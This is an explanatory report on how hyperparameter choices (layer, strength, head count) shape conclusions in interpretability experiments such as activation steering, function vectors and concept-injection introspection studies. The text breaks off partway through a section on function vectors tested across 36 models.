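# Proof of concept versus tuned performance in interpretability experiments, and when to avoid tuning for each task

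## Interventions on a model's internals and the settings they need

Interpretability research studies how a neural network computes its outputs. In much of this research, a researcher intervenes on a language model by changing some of the numbers inside it while it runs, then looks at how the output changes. Any such experiment involves choices that the hypothesis does not settle. For example, someone who suspects that a model represents "give the opposite" as a direction in its internal space still has to decide where in the model to add that direction, and how much of it.

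A researcher can run a proof of concept by fixing the intervention's settings once and checking whether the effect appears at all. Researchers can also search over many settings, often separately for each task, and report the best score as a tuned performance. Both approaches are legitimate, but they support different conclusions, and readers can't tell from a score alone which approach produced it.

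### Layers, heads and the residual stream

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In Llama 2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. The vectors the model computes along the way are called its activations.

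Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads carry information from one token position to another, and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector they receive, so the vector is a running total:

h at layer ℓ = h at layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that the stream at any layer equals the initial vector plus everything earlier parts have added. A researcher can therefore isolate one part's contribution or add a new one. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token.

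### Steering

The simplest intervention adds a vector of the researcher's own:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the residual-stream vector at a chosen layer and token position, v is a steering vector of the same length, and α is the steering strength, which multiplies v. The arrow means that the sum replaces h. The rest of the model then runs as usual.

A common way to compute v is to take a difference of averages. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built each vector from 250 pairs of prompts. The prompts in a pair differed only in the last token, which gave an answer that either matched the target behaviour or went against it. Braun subtracted the activation for the opposing answer from the activation for the matching one, then averaged the differences.

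This report uses an invented example from here on. A researcher shows a 28-layer model prompts such as "hot → cold, tall → short, early →", then the same prompts with the pairs scrambled. The difference between the average activations is the antonym vector, v. The researcher then gives the model a bare word, "wide →", adds v, scaled by a factor α, at some layer, and checks whether the model answers "narrow". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) built a real vector of this sort in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* by averaging the activations of the open model GPT-J over antonym prompts. Adding this average at layer 12 made the model produce antonyms of bare words with 24.3% accuracy.

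If the steering strength α is too small, the model's answer stays the same, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) says the choice of strength "remains largely heuristic" and suggests making it in two steps. The researcher first finds the largest strength at which the model still behaves sensibly, before its probability concentrates on a few tokens or its output stops depending on the prompt. The researcher then picks the strength below that maximum that brings out the wanted concept most while keeping the loss of quality within a limit, which the researcher still has to choose.

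Researchers typically choose the steering layer and strength by manual sweeps, according to *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026). The paper's method avoids both choices by steering at every layer and training a small gate to set the strength from the current activation. However, training the gate still involves choosing hyperparameters.

### Patching, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits

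Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs. In the first, the model processes a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations. In the second, it processes a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces one component's activation with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris", that component matters for the answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls this denoising, and uses "noising" for the reverse, which patches a corrupted activation into a clean run. Denoising tests whether a component is enough to restore the answer, and noising tests whether the answer depends on it. The two tests can give different results.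 For example, if the answer requires both components A and B, restoring A alone doesn't bring it back, but corrupting A alone destroys it. Ablation is a blunter method that overwrites an activation with zeros or with its average over a dataset.

The result also depends on the metric, which could be the probability of "Paris" or the logit difference (the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome"). Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, partly because researchers who measure probability can miss components that push against the right answer.

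A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that a researcher trains to predict some property from activations, such as whether the prompt contains antonym pairs. High accuracy shows that the property can be decoded from the activations, but Barez and colleagues stress that the model may not use it, since later layers may ignore it. More flexible probes tend to score higher, but they may be computing the property themselves instead of decoding something the model already represents.

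Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are networks that learn to rewrite an activation as a few active features out of a large dictionary. The standard version minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ĥ is the reconstruction of h, z is the list of feature activations, and λ sets the penalty for having features active. Another version drops λ and keeps only the k largest features, with k commonly between 32 and 150. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs that differ only in their random seed often share fewer than half of their features. A researcher who goes looking for an antonym feature is therefore searching a dictionary that depends partly on training choices and partly on chance.

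Circuit discovery looks for the subset of components and connections that produces a behaviour. The Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC) algorithm starts at the output and works backwards, patching each connection in turn and deleting it if the metric changes by less than a threshold τ. Raising τ deletes more connections, so the researcher's choice of τ partly determines the circuit's size. Edge attribution patching is faster because it uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once. The researcher can then keep the highest-scoring connections, but must choose how many.

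| Method | What the researcher has to choose |
|---|---|
| Steering | Layer, token positions, strength, prompts for building the vector |
| Activation patching and ablation | Components, layers (one or several together), token position, corrupted prompt or replacement value, direction, metric |
| Probe | Layer, token position, linear or nonlinear classifier |
| Sparse autoencoder | Layer, dictionary size, λ or k |
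| Circuit discovery | Unit of analysis, type of ablation, metric, threshold or number of connections |

### Default, shared and per-task settings

A hyperparameter is a quantity that the researcher chooses and the method does not learn. For the antonym vector v, the layer and the strength α are hyperparameters, but the entries of v are not, because the method computes them from the prompts. A setting is one combination of hyperparameter values, such as layer 9 with strength 1. With 28 layers and ten candidate strengths, there are 280 settings, and more if the token position also varies.

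A default setting is one that the researcher fixes in advance, usually by copying earlier work or following a simple rule. Braun used a layer from an earlier study, steering at layer 13 with strength 1 on 36 datasets unless otherwise stated. Todd and colleagues followed a rule in the main comparison of their function vectors (steering vectors built from attention-head outputs), adding them about a third of the way through each model's layers. A default may still have been tuned, because the people who first used it may have found it by a search, possibly on the same data.

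A shared setting is one setting for all tasks, either a default or one tuned on the pooled tasks. Per-task tuning chooses a separate setting for each task by its score on that task. *Painless Activation Steering* (2025) gives an idea of how large a search can be. It reports validation accuracy on 15 behaviour tasks and three models, for layers 8 to 25 and strengths from 0.25 to 32. A researcher could use the same computation to choose a shared setting, by taking the layer and strength with the best average over the 15 tasks, or to tune per task, by taking the best pair for each one.

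Suppose the researcher with the antonym vector builds two more vectors, for plurals and for French translation, and tries three settings on each. The table gives invented percentages of correct answers.

| Setting | Antonyms | Plurals | French | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, strength 1 (default) | 30 | 60 | 10 | 33 |
| Layer 12, strength 2 | 45 | 70 | 20 | 45 |
| Layer 15, strength 4 | 40 | 50 | 35 | 42 |
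| Best setting for each task | 45 | 70 | 35 | 50 |

Nine measurements can be reported as an average of 33% with the default setting, 45% with the best shared setting, or 50% with per-task tuning. On the data used for choosing settings, per-task tuning can never average lower than a shared setting, because it takes the best result for each task. Some of its advantage may be luck with the particular words, an upward error called selection bias.

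### Training, validation and test data

Researchers usually guard against that error by dividing the examples into three parts. With 300 antonym pairs, a researcher might build v from 100 (the training data), compare settings on another 100 (the validation data), and measure the final score on the last 100 (the test data). The test data are held out, meaning they aren't used to choose the setting. O'Reilly's *Using a hold-out test set* explains that a validation score used to pick hyperparameters is biased, so it is no longer a good estimate of performance on new data.

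In practice, researchers often don't follow the ideal three-way split into training, validation and test sets. Lecture slides from ML Foundations contrast it with a typical workflow that has only a training set and a test set, and uses the test set repeatedly. Examples used to choose a setting serve as validation data, even if they are labeled as test data. A researcher who sees a poor test score at layer 9 and moves to layer 12 has therefore used the test words for validation.

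With a true default, there is no setting to choose, so no validation set is needed. Braun's main experiments need only prompts for building each vector and prompts for testing, which Braun keeps strictly separate.

### Five claims about one vector

The same settings won't suit all five claims the researcher could make with the antonym vector: that the effect exists, that it is large, that it holds across tasks, that this method beats another, and that the model really works this way.

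Showing that an effect exists requires the least tuning. If the unsteered model gives an antonym for 2% of bare words and steering at the default setting raises that to 30%, one setting is enough, as long as the researcher fixed it beforehand or measured the score on held-out words. The researcher also needs a control, such as a random vector of the same length at the same layer. Barez and colleagues list missing baselines of this kind among the field's common faults. If the score had stayed at 2%, the researcher could conclude much less, because the layer or the strength might have been wrong.

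The 30% figure, measured at layer 9 with strength 1, is a poor guide to how large the effect can be, since the table already shows 45% at layer 12. To claim a largest possible effect, the researcher has to search over settings, report how widely they searched, and measure the best setting again on held-out words. They should also report how much the intervention damages the text, because steering is not very useful if the model answers "narrow" and then produces nonsense. Braun cites earlier findings that high strengths degrade text.

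The claim that an intervention works across tasks can mean that one setting works for every task, in which case the evidence has to come from a single row of the table. It can also mean that every task has some setting that works, which is a weaker claim that per-task tuning can support. French translation reaches 10% under the default setting and 35% at its best, so it might meet the second standard but not the first. In Braun's experiments, which used a fixed setting, steering effects varied widely between behaviours and between individual prompts. Uneven tuning cannot explain this variation, because no dataset got special treatment. But a dataset with weak effects might still have needed a different steering strength, which Braun lists among the possible causes of unreliable steering.

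When comparing methods, a comparable tuning budget for each matters more than the absolute scores. The tuning budget is the number of settings tried, together with the data and computation used to try them. Suppose a vector made from a probe's weights scores 40% at its default setting, while the antonym vector scores 30% at one setting and 45% at another. If the researcher tried 280 settings for the antonym vector and only one for the probe vector, the antonym vector's five-point lead may come entirely from the larger search.

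The last claim is that, without steering, the model represents the task along v when given antonym pairs and uses that representation to answer. A steering score cannot establish this by itself. Successful steering is evidence that the direction influences behaviour, but Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention can affect several features at once, or work through pathways that have little to do with the mechanism under study. Tuning can make the problem worse, because a search for the highest score can select a strength that pushes h far beyond any value the model reaches on its own. Better evidence would come from removing the direction while the model processes real antonym examples and checking whether it stops producing antonyms. The researcher would then check whether the result holds with a dataset average in place of zeros, with another metric, and at neighbouring layers. If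 it appears under only one of these settings, it may be due to that setting.

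## What an experiment with untuned settings can show

Suppose the researcher's antonym scores, 30% at the default setting and 2% without steering, come from 100 fresh test words. These scores show that steering has an effect, even though nobody tuned the layer or the strength. The best setting must do at least as well as the default, so a lack of tuning can only have made the effect look too small.

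### The lower-bound argument

Let θ stand for a setting and S(θ) for its true score, which is the percentage of correct answers the model would give at that setting over an unlimited supply of test words. Let θ₀ be the default setting and S* the highest true score that any available setting reaches. Since θ₀ is one of the available settings,

S(θ₀) ≤ S*

A clear effect at θ₀ therefore establishes that the effect exists, and it puts a floor under how large anyone could make it.

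The researcher can only estimate S(θ₀). With 30 correct answers out of 100, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 4.6 percentage points, so the one-sided 95% lower limit is about 22% (30 − 1.645 × 4.6). The unsteered score of 2 out of 100 has an upper limit of about 6%. The researcher can therefore say that steering raises the score and that the best achievable score is very likely at least 22%.

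A low score at θ₀, by contrast, does not limit how high S* could be. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a paper on whether models can report changes to their own activations, recommends replacing "no significant difference" with a bound on how large the undetected effect could be. Such a bound is more informative than a bare null result, but it covers only the settings the researcher tested.

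The argument holds only if θ₀ is independent of the test data, so it fails if the researcher changes layers after seeing a poor test score. The sampling error must also reflect the number of independent examples. Ten words in ten prompts each are closer to ten independent examples than to a hundred. If "achievable" means achievable without ruining the text, the score at θ₀ is a lower bound on achievable performance only if θ₀ also leaves the text unruined.

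### What the controls rule out

Comparing the steered model with the unsteered one shows that adding v does something. It doesn't show that the antonym relation in v is responsible, because adding any vector disturbs the model. Three controls narrow this down:

- A random vector of the same length, added at the same layer, shows what a disturbance of that size does by itself. Several random vectors are better than one, since a single one may happen to point somewhere useful.
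- A vector from another task, such as plurals, has the structure of a real task vector. It may push the model towards answering with a single word, which would raise the antonym score a little without any knowledge of antonyms.
- A vector built from prompts with shuffled labels comes from the same words in the same layout. Only the pairing of each word with its opposite is missing.

The claim is then about the difference between the score with v and the score with the control. The lower-bound argument also holds for this difference, as long as the researcher measures both scores at θ₀.

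*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* points out that giving a random vector the same length as a concept vector makes the two disturbances equal in size but not in the damage they do. A random vector might leave the model's text intact while a concept vector of the same length garbles it, or the reverse. The researcher can check by asking the model some unrelated questions under each vector and comparing how much its answers deteriorate.

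### The function-vector study of 2023

Todd and colleagues' work on function vectors is a good example because its main results use one simple setting for dozens of tasks. They studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, and asked whether a few attention heads carry information about which task it is.

For each task, they ran the model on 100 prompts with ten worked examples each and averaged every head's output at the last token. They then took 25 prompts per task with the answers shuffled, so that the examples no longer showed a consistent relation. While the model processed a shuffled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and measured the change in the probability of the right answer:

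indirect effect = P(right answer, head replaced) − P(right answer, head unchanged)

Averaging this over prompts and tasks gives the head's average indirect effect. The researchers ranked all 448 heads in GPT-J by their average over 18 tasks and used the same top ten for every task. They got each task's function vector by adding up those ten heads' average outputs on that task.

They chose ten heads because accuracy on most of the 18 tasks rose little beyond about that number, although some tasks kept improving with more. They therefore tuned the number of heads loosely on the pooled tasks and used the same number for every task. For larger models, they increased it roughly in proportion to the total number of heads. They added each vector about a third of the way through the model without scaling it, which amounts to a steering strength of 1.

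The table gives average accuracy on six tasks (antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, English to French, past tense and plurals) when the prompt contains only the question and no examples.

| Model | Heads used | Layer | Without vector | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 10 | 9 of 28 | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 50 | 15 of 44 | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 100 | 26 of 80 | 8.2% | 83.8% |

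On 34 more tasks, accuracy with the vector averaged 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B. The paper doesn't give average accuracy without the vector for these tasks, but its plots of each task show that accuracy was much lower without it on most of them.

These percentages count only the questions that the model answers correctly when it sees ten examples, so 57.5% is not a share of all questions. This filter makes sense in a study of how the model carries task information, since a vector can't be expected to supply a French word that the model doesn't know. Todd and colleagues also ran GPT-J without the filter and found similar results, with slightly lower scores on a few tasks.

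It is less clear how far the researchers fixed the layer in advance. The paper's appendix says they found that the layer a third of the way through "works well in practice", and the paper plots accuracy for insertion at every layer. They had probably compared layers before settling on this rule, perhaps on the same tasks.

Picking the best layer hardly affects the existence claim. Scores for GPT-J varied by about two points between random seeds. If the layers differed only by that much chance variation, picking the best of 28 would add three or four points, but the vector added 52. The layer plots also show strong effects across a broad range of early and middle layers, then a sharp drop about two thirds of the way through, whereas an effect that depended on a lucky choice of layer would look more like a single spike.

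Some of the paper's tests come closer to a true default, because the researchers kept GPT-J's layer 9 and moved to new conditions. On 20 other prompt layouts, the vectors raised average accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%. The researchers also put words into ordinary sentences such as "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means". Across five such sentences, GPT-J continued with an antonym at most 2.7% of the time without the antonym vector and between 46.0% and 67.7% of the time with it. Most of the 34 additional tasks were also of a new kind, in which the answer is already in the prompt, such as picking the fruit out of a list of words. The researchers had ranked the heads only on tasks where the answer isn't in the prompt.

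They also tried combining vectors by addition and subtraction. From the vectors for "copy the last item in the list", "give the capital of the first country" and "copy the first item", they computed one for "give the capital of the last country". GPT-J reached 60% with this vector, compared with 32% when it saw ten examples of the task. The same method gave only 7% for antonyms and 6% for French. The 60% result is enough to show that such combinations can work. The low scores don't rule out combining antonym or French vectors, since another layer or strength might have done better.

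Some single-task function vectors also failed, having little effect on four of the 18 tasks used to rank GPT-J's heads (lowercasing a letter, naming an athlete's sport, synonyms and sentiment). The same question of how to interpret a weak result comes up in a later test of function vectors on 36 models.

### What the heads turned out to represent

Showing that a vector can trigger a task doesn't show what the vector represents. Todd and colleagues described function vectors as robust to changes of context. Their results across the 20 prompt layouts support this, but the layouts differed mainly in labels and punctuation, and all asked open-ended questions. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared open-ended English prompts, open-ended prompts in another language, and multiple-choice questions. They found that function vectors for the same concept were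 nearly orthogonal (pointed in almost unrelated directions) between open-ended and multiple-choice formats.

In one example, the prompt mixes antonyms with French translations and ends with "salty". An antonym vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 points. An antonym vector from multiple-choice prompts instead raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because the answers in those prompts began with one.

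Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads whose outputs group prompts by concept regardless of format. In all four models, none of the top five heads by this measure were among the top five by indirect effect. Vectors built from these concept heads had smaller effects when the formats matched but worked more consistently when the formats differed. Function vectors still steer strongly within a format, so the original claim that they exist holds. But it doesn't follow that a vector able to trigger antonyms is the model's general representation of "opposite".

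Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, tested three small Pythia models on tasks where they had to infer a hidden rule about pairs of numbers from four examples and answer A or B. Among the heads that responded to the example labels, some supported the right answer ("writers") and others suppressed it ("cancellers"). Setting the cancellers' outputs to zero raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and task. However, the models were not very good at these tasks to begin with. The largest gain was from 54.6% to 61.4% on a task with two possible answers.

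In the same case, removing the writers lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 0.25 nats (a unit of log-probability), and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing both groups barely changed it. A researcher who had tested only the whole group might have concluded that these heads do nothing. So the choice of which components to group can hide an effect, just as a poor choice of layer can.

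### Concept injection, an existence claim at a searched setting

Researchers also make existence claims after a search. For example, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) tests whether a model can notice a change to its activations. Lindsey told the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into it and asked whether it detected one, while adding a steering vector for a concept such as "dust". Lindsey built each vector by taking the model's activations for a prompt such as "Tell me about dust" and subtracting the average for other words.

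A trial counted as a success only if the model said coherently that it noticed an injected thought, named the concept correctly, and reported the detection before mentioning the word. The last condition matters because a steered model tends to talk about the concept anyway, and could infer from its own text that something had happened. Lindsey swept over layers and injection strengths with 50 concepts. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and a strength of 2. Without an injection, it and the other production models tested gave no false positives in 100 trials.

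The 20% is the best result of a sweep, so it is probably somewhat too high as an estimate for that setting. But luck in the search can't plausibly explain all of it. No false positives in 100 trials is compatible with a true false positive rate of at most about 3%. If injections succeeded only 3% of the time, the probability of ten or more successes in 50 trials would be about two in a million. Even the best of a hundred settings would reach that many in less than one in a thousand searches. So the injection changed what the model reported, although this calculation doesn't show why.

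In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and reported results for every layer tested instead of only the best one. Averaged over injection strengths, the share of coherent responses that reported an injection ranged across layers from 3.6% to 53.9% for Qwen and from 4.3% to 31.7% for Llama. Neither model gave a false positive, though there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. Responses named the correct concept much less often, at most 13.9% of the time for Qwen. About three quarters of the wrong concepts Qwen named were "apple".

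Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, searched for the best setting on Gemma 3 27B, chose layer 37 and strength 4, and used it for most of their experiments. Their results also show that a measured score can be a correct lower bound and still be far below what the model can achieve. At strength 2, the model detected 10.8% of injections with no false positives. After they removed a direction associated with refusing requests, it detected 63.8%, with 7.3% false positives.

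Their results for the base model, which has not yet been trained as an assistant, show why the false-positive rate is essential. It reported an injection in about 40% of trials with one, twice Opus 4.1's success rate, but also in 42.3% of trials without one.

### Effects with the wrong explanation

A low score can have other explanations. If an antonym vector raises accuracy from 2% to 4%, it may only make adjectives more likely, and a few of them happen to be right. In concept injection, the obvious alternative is that the vector makes the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question.

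Lindsey checked this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers from Opus 4.1. That result may not hold for other models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) ran a similar comparison on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B at 40 combinations of layer and strength. Real introspection should change the answer to the question about injected thoughts but not the answers to questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater?" The paper treats a general bias towards "yes" as a serious confound in small models and switches to tests that such a bias can't affect.

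Lederman and Mahowald found little general bias but a lot of bias tied to the experiment's wording. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better settings, it claimed in 29% of cases to feel as though it had hands. It also said "yes" in 16.3% of coherent trials when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. They concluded that some of the detection was real because Qwen's detection rate for real injections was higher still at those settings. Unsteered trials produced no false positives, so a researcher who used only those trials as a control would have credited all of the "yes" answers to introspection.

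Lindsey found that random vectors had to be much longer than successful concept vectors before Opus 4.1 noticed anything, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials. This shows that detection depends on more than the size of the change. But since the model did notice some random vectors, a vector doesn't have to carry a recognisable concept to be detected.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) asked whether the models detect interventions specifically or anything unusual. They added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept but its activations were left unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often reported an injected thought in these trials. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, the models still couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart. Singh and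 colleagues conclude that success on the original task may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. A failure at the settings they used could not have established that the models lack introspection, and they don't conclude that it did.

The effect remains, but this changes what researchers should call it. How much the name matters depends partly on how they define introspection. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents facts about its own representations. Zou, Sun and colleagues reply in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) that detecting a change in its own activations counts as introspection, as long as the model's report depends on the change, doesn't come from reading its own output, and isn't just the injected concept put into words. Researchers can't use the measured scores to choose between these definitions.

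### Existence without reliability

The other objection, that an effect can exist and still be too unreliable to matter, is correct, and the lower-bound argument does not refute it. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and notes that models fail on most trials. When the prompt didn't explain the experiment and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested awareness of the injection.

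Function vectors also work better on some tasks than others. In one of the paper's experiments on GPT-J, accuracy at the default layer ranged from 19.7% for past tense to 83.2% for capital cities, so the average of 57.5% is not enough to predict accuracy on a new task. To measure reliability, a researcher would have to sample tasks, prompts and concepts from the range people want to use the method on, and report the spread as well as the average.

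An unreliable effect can still show that something is possible. With suitable controls, a 20% success rate at noticing injected concepts refutes the claim that models never notice them. But that rate is far too low for someone who wants to rely on a model's reports to tell whether its activations have changed.

### Tuned results can prove existence too

The lower-bound argument works for any setting chosen without the test data, not just the default. Suppose a researcher tries 280 settings on validation words, picks the best one, θ₁, and measures it once on 100 new words. The test score is an unbiased estimate of S(θ₁), and S(θ₁) ≤ S* for the same reason as before. If 41 of the new words come out right, the lower limit on the best achievable score is about 33%, which is stronger than the 22% from the default setting.

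Zou and colleagues injected a concept at one of ten positions in a prompt, or at none, and asked the model where it was. They chose the layer and strength for each of three models on separate calibration data, then tested on prompts with new words in the ten positions. The models named the right position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing and less than 10% when the injected vectors were random ones of the same length. These results are as strong a proof that the models can locate an injected concept as results from any default setting would be. However, they apply to a selected group of concepts, because the researchers kept only the 300 that had worked best during calibration.

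Singh and colleagues used a less demanding method. They searched with few trials per setting, then reran the best setting with 250 trials per concept. Fresh trials remove any advantage the setting got from lucky responses during the search. But if the concepts are the same, the setting may still suit them better than it suits others.

The case for leaving settings untuned is therefore mostly practical. Sweeps take many trials. Lederman and Mahowald's main experiment on Qwen took 61,575 because it crossed 821 concepts with 15 layers and 5 strengths. With default settings, a researcher with few examples can use more of them for the test, and others can repeat the experiment more easily because they need only one layer and one strength.

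A search also adds decisions that readers may not notice. For Llama, Lederman and Mahowald kept only the strengths at which peak detection reached at least 25% and enough responses stayed coherent. They disclose this filter, and it does little to weaken a claim that detection occurs at all. But it raises their reported average detection rate, and a reader who saw only that average would not know. Using a default setting leaves fewer such choices to make.

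A researcher can check an intervention without using the result being studied by testing it on a different outcome. Before their injection experiments, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, confirmed that their "cat" vector made the model talk about cats. Similarly, the researcher with the antonym vector could find a strength that leaves ordinary text fluent, then use it on the antonym test before looking at any antonym scores.

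## How an untuned setting can hide a real effect

Suppose the antonym vector had left accuracy at 2% when the researcher added it at layer 9 with strength 1. The vector might have nothing to do with opposites, or that strength might have been too weak to change any answers, or so strong that the model's text turned into nonsense. Accuracy would be about the same in all three cases.

### From no effect to broken text

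The useful range of strengths, between those that change nothing and those that break the text, can be narrow.

In May 2024, Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had turned up one sparse-autoencoder feature. Experimenters later tried to make the open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct do the same with the Eiffel Tower. They took an Eiffel Tower feature from layer 15 of 32, used its direction as a steering vector of length 1, and tried a range of strengths on 50 prompts. Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 for mentioning the tower, following the instruction and fluency.

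At low strengths, the grades matched those of the unsteered model. When the strength reached about half the typical length of an activation at that layer, the tower began to appear in the answers, and the other two grades dropped abruptly. At higher strengths, the tower disappeared because the model produced little except repeated fragments such as "E E E E".

Even the best strength was a compromise, with average grades of about 0.75 for mentioning the tower, 1.5 for following the instruction and 1.0 for fluency. The plain average of these grades is 1.08, while a model that never mentions the tower but is otherwise perfect averages 1.33. A researcher using the plain average would therefore have chosen a strength of zero. The experimenters instead used the harmonic mean, which is zero whenever any of the three grades is zero.

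The useful range of strengths also depended on the prompt. When asked "Who are you?", the model described itself as a large metal structure at strength 8 and produced gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the Eiffel Tower at 11. Each strength worked on only one of the two prompts. The success rate at a given strength is the share of prompts whose useful range includes that strength, so a low rate can mean that many prompts respond, but at different strengths.

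Copying a strength from earlier work would almost always have failed here. Anthropic had mentioned strengths of 5 to 10 times a feature's highest observed activation. The Eiffel Tower feature's highest activation was 4.77, which gives strengths of about 24 to 48, and Llama's text broke down almost every time above 20.

How the experimenters applied the vector also mattered. When they held the feature at a fixed level instead of adding a fixed amount, the model mentioned the tower more often, and the other grades didn't drop.

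### Strength relative to the activation

A strength of 8 means little unless the reader knows how long the vectors are. A more useful quantity is the relative strength,

r = α‖v‖ / ‖h‖

which is the length of the added vector divided by the length of the activation it joins. Transformers rescale the residual-stream vector to a standard size before each attention and MLP step, so later parts of the model respond mainly to the direction of h + αv. If v is perpendicular to h, the sum points away from h by an angle of arctan(r). This is about 6° for r = 0.1, 27° for r = 0.5, 45° for r = 1 and 72° for r = 3.

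In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the length of the activations is roughly equal to the layer number. Adding a vector of length 1 with strength 8 therefore gives a strength relative to the activations of about 1.6 at layer 5, 0.5 at layer 15 and 0.3 at layer 25. A researcher who compares layers at the same raw strength also changes the relative strength, and may reject a late layer where a higher raw strength would have worked.

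Steering vectors made from a difference of averages don't have length 1, so strength 1 can add a vector of a different length for each task. If the antonym vector has length 4 at layer 9 and the activations there have length 40, strength 1 gives r = 0.1. It would take strength 5 to reach half the activation's length, where the Eiffel Tower feature began to work. That threshold is only a starting point, because it comes from one feature in one model and some directions affect the output more than others. But a researcher can use r to keep the relative size of the added vector the same at another layer or in another model.

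### Function vectors on 36 models

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, give the best measurement of how much a default setting can miss. They tested the function vectors of Todd and colleagues on 36 models from 14 families, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. Their 11 tasks were antonyms, past tense, capital cities, and translation between English and French, Spanish, German or Italian in both directions. (Their estimate of computing time counts only nine tasks for function vectors.)

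On each task, the experiment compared each model's accuracy with the vector and no examples to its accuracy with five worked examples and no vector. If a model gets 80% of antonyms right with five examples and 40% with only the vector, the vector recovers half of the five-shot accuracy.

They searched over three hyperparameters:

- the number of attention heads in the vector, from 2, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024
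- the strength, from 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64
- the layer, from all the layers in the model

A 32-layer model with enough heads has 2,048 settings per task. The settings included high strengths because the sum of a few heads' outputs can be small compared with the activation it is added to. The default used strength 1, with either 2 or 16 heads in models of up to 14 billion parameters and either 2 or 64 heads in larger ones.

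They also tested task vectors, a related method that replaces the whole activation at one layer with an activation from a prompt containing examples. The layer was the only hyperparameter they searched over. The table shows the percentage of model-task pairs whose accuracy exceeded each share of five-shot accuracy.

| Method | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default heads and strength | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
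| Function vector, full search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, layer search | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The default row is already partly tuned. According to the formula in the paper's appendix, each score is the maximum over all the layers and head counts in its row. For a 32-layer model, each default score is therefore the best of 64 settings (two head counts times 32 layers). If the researchers had also fixed the layer, for example a third of the way through each model, the default percentages could only have been the same or lower.

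Under the default settings, 53% of pairs failed to recover half of their five-shot accuracy. When the researchers varied the strength and the number of heads more widely, that fell by 29 points, to 24%. The full search included the defaults, so no pair that passed under the defaults could fail after it. The 29-point figure is uncertain because the paper describes only one set of 50 word pairs per task, and the best of 2,048 scores on the same set is partly luck. But luck is unlikely to explain most of the drop, because many of the failing pairs would have had to cross the threshold by chance.

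The best strength varied between models and, to some extent, between tasks. Strength 1 worked for some models, but others needed a higher or lower one. The best layer also varied widely. Task vectors often did well at their best layer but poorly on average over all layers, so a researcher who picked one layer at random would usually have seen little effect.

Even after the full search, 24% of pairs didn't recover half of their five-shot accuracy. Some models didn't respond at any layer, and translation from English into other languages went badly in many models. An unlucky default is no longer a good explanation for these failures, at least within the range the researchers searched.

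### More heads and a weaker claim

The search recovered some effects at settings that change how to interpret them. On the capital-city task with the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral v0.3, the function vector had no useful effect until Da Silva and colleagues built it from 128 of the model's 1,024 heads. Accuracy then kept rising up to 512 heads, half of the total. In GPT-J, a vector built from 2 of 448 heads came close to the best accuracy on the same task.

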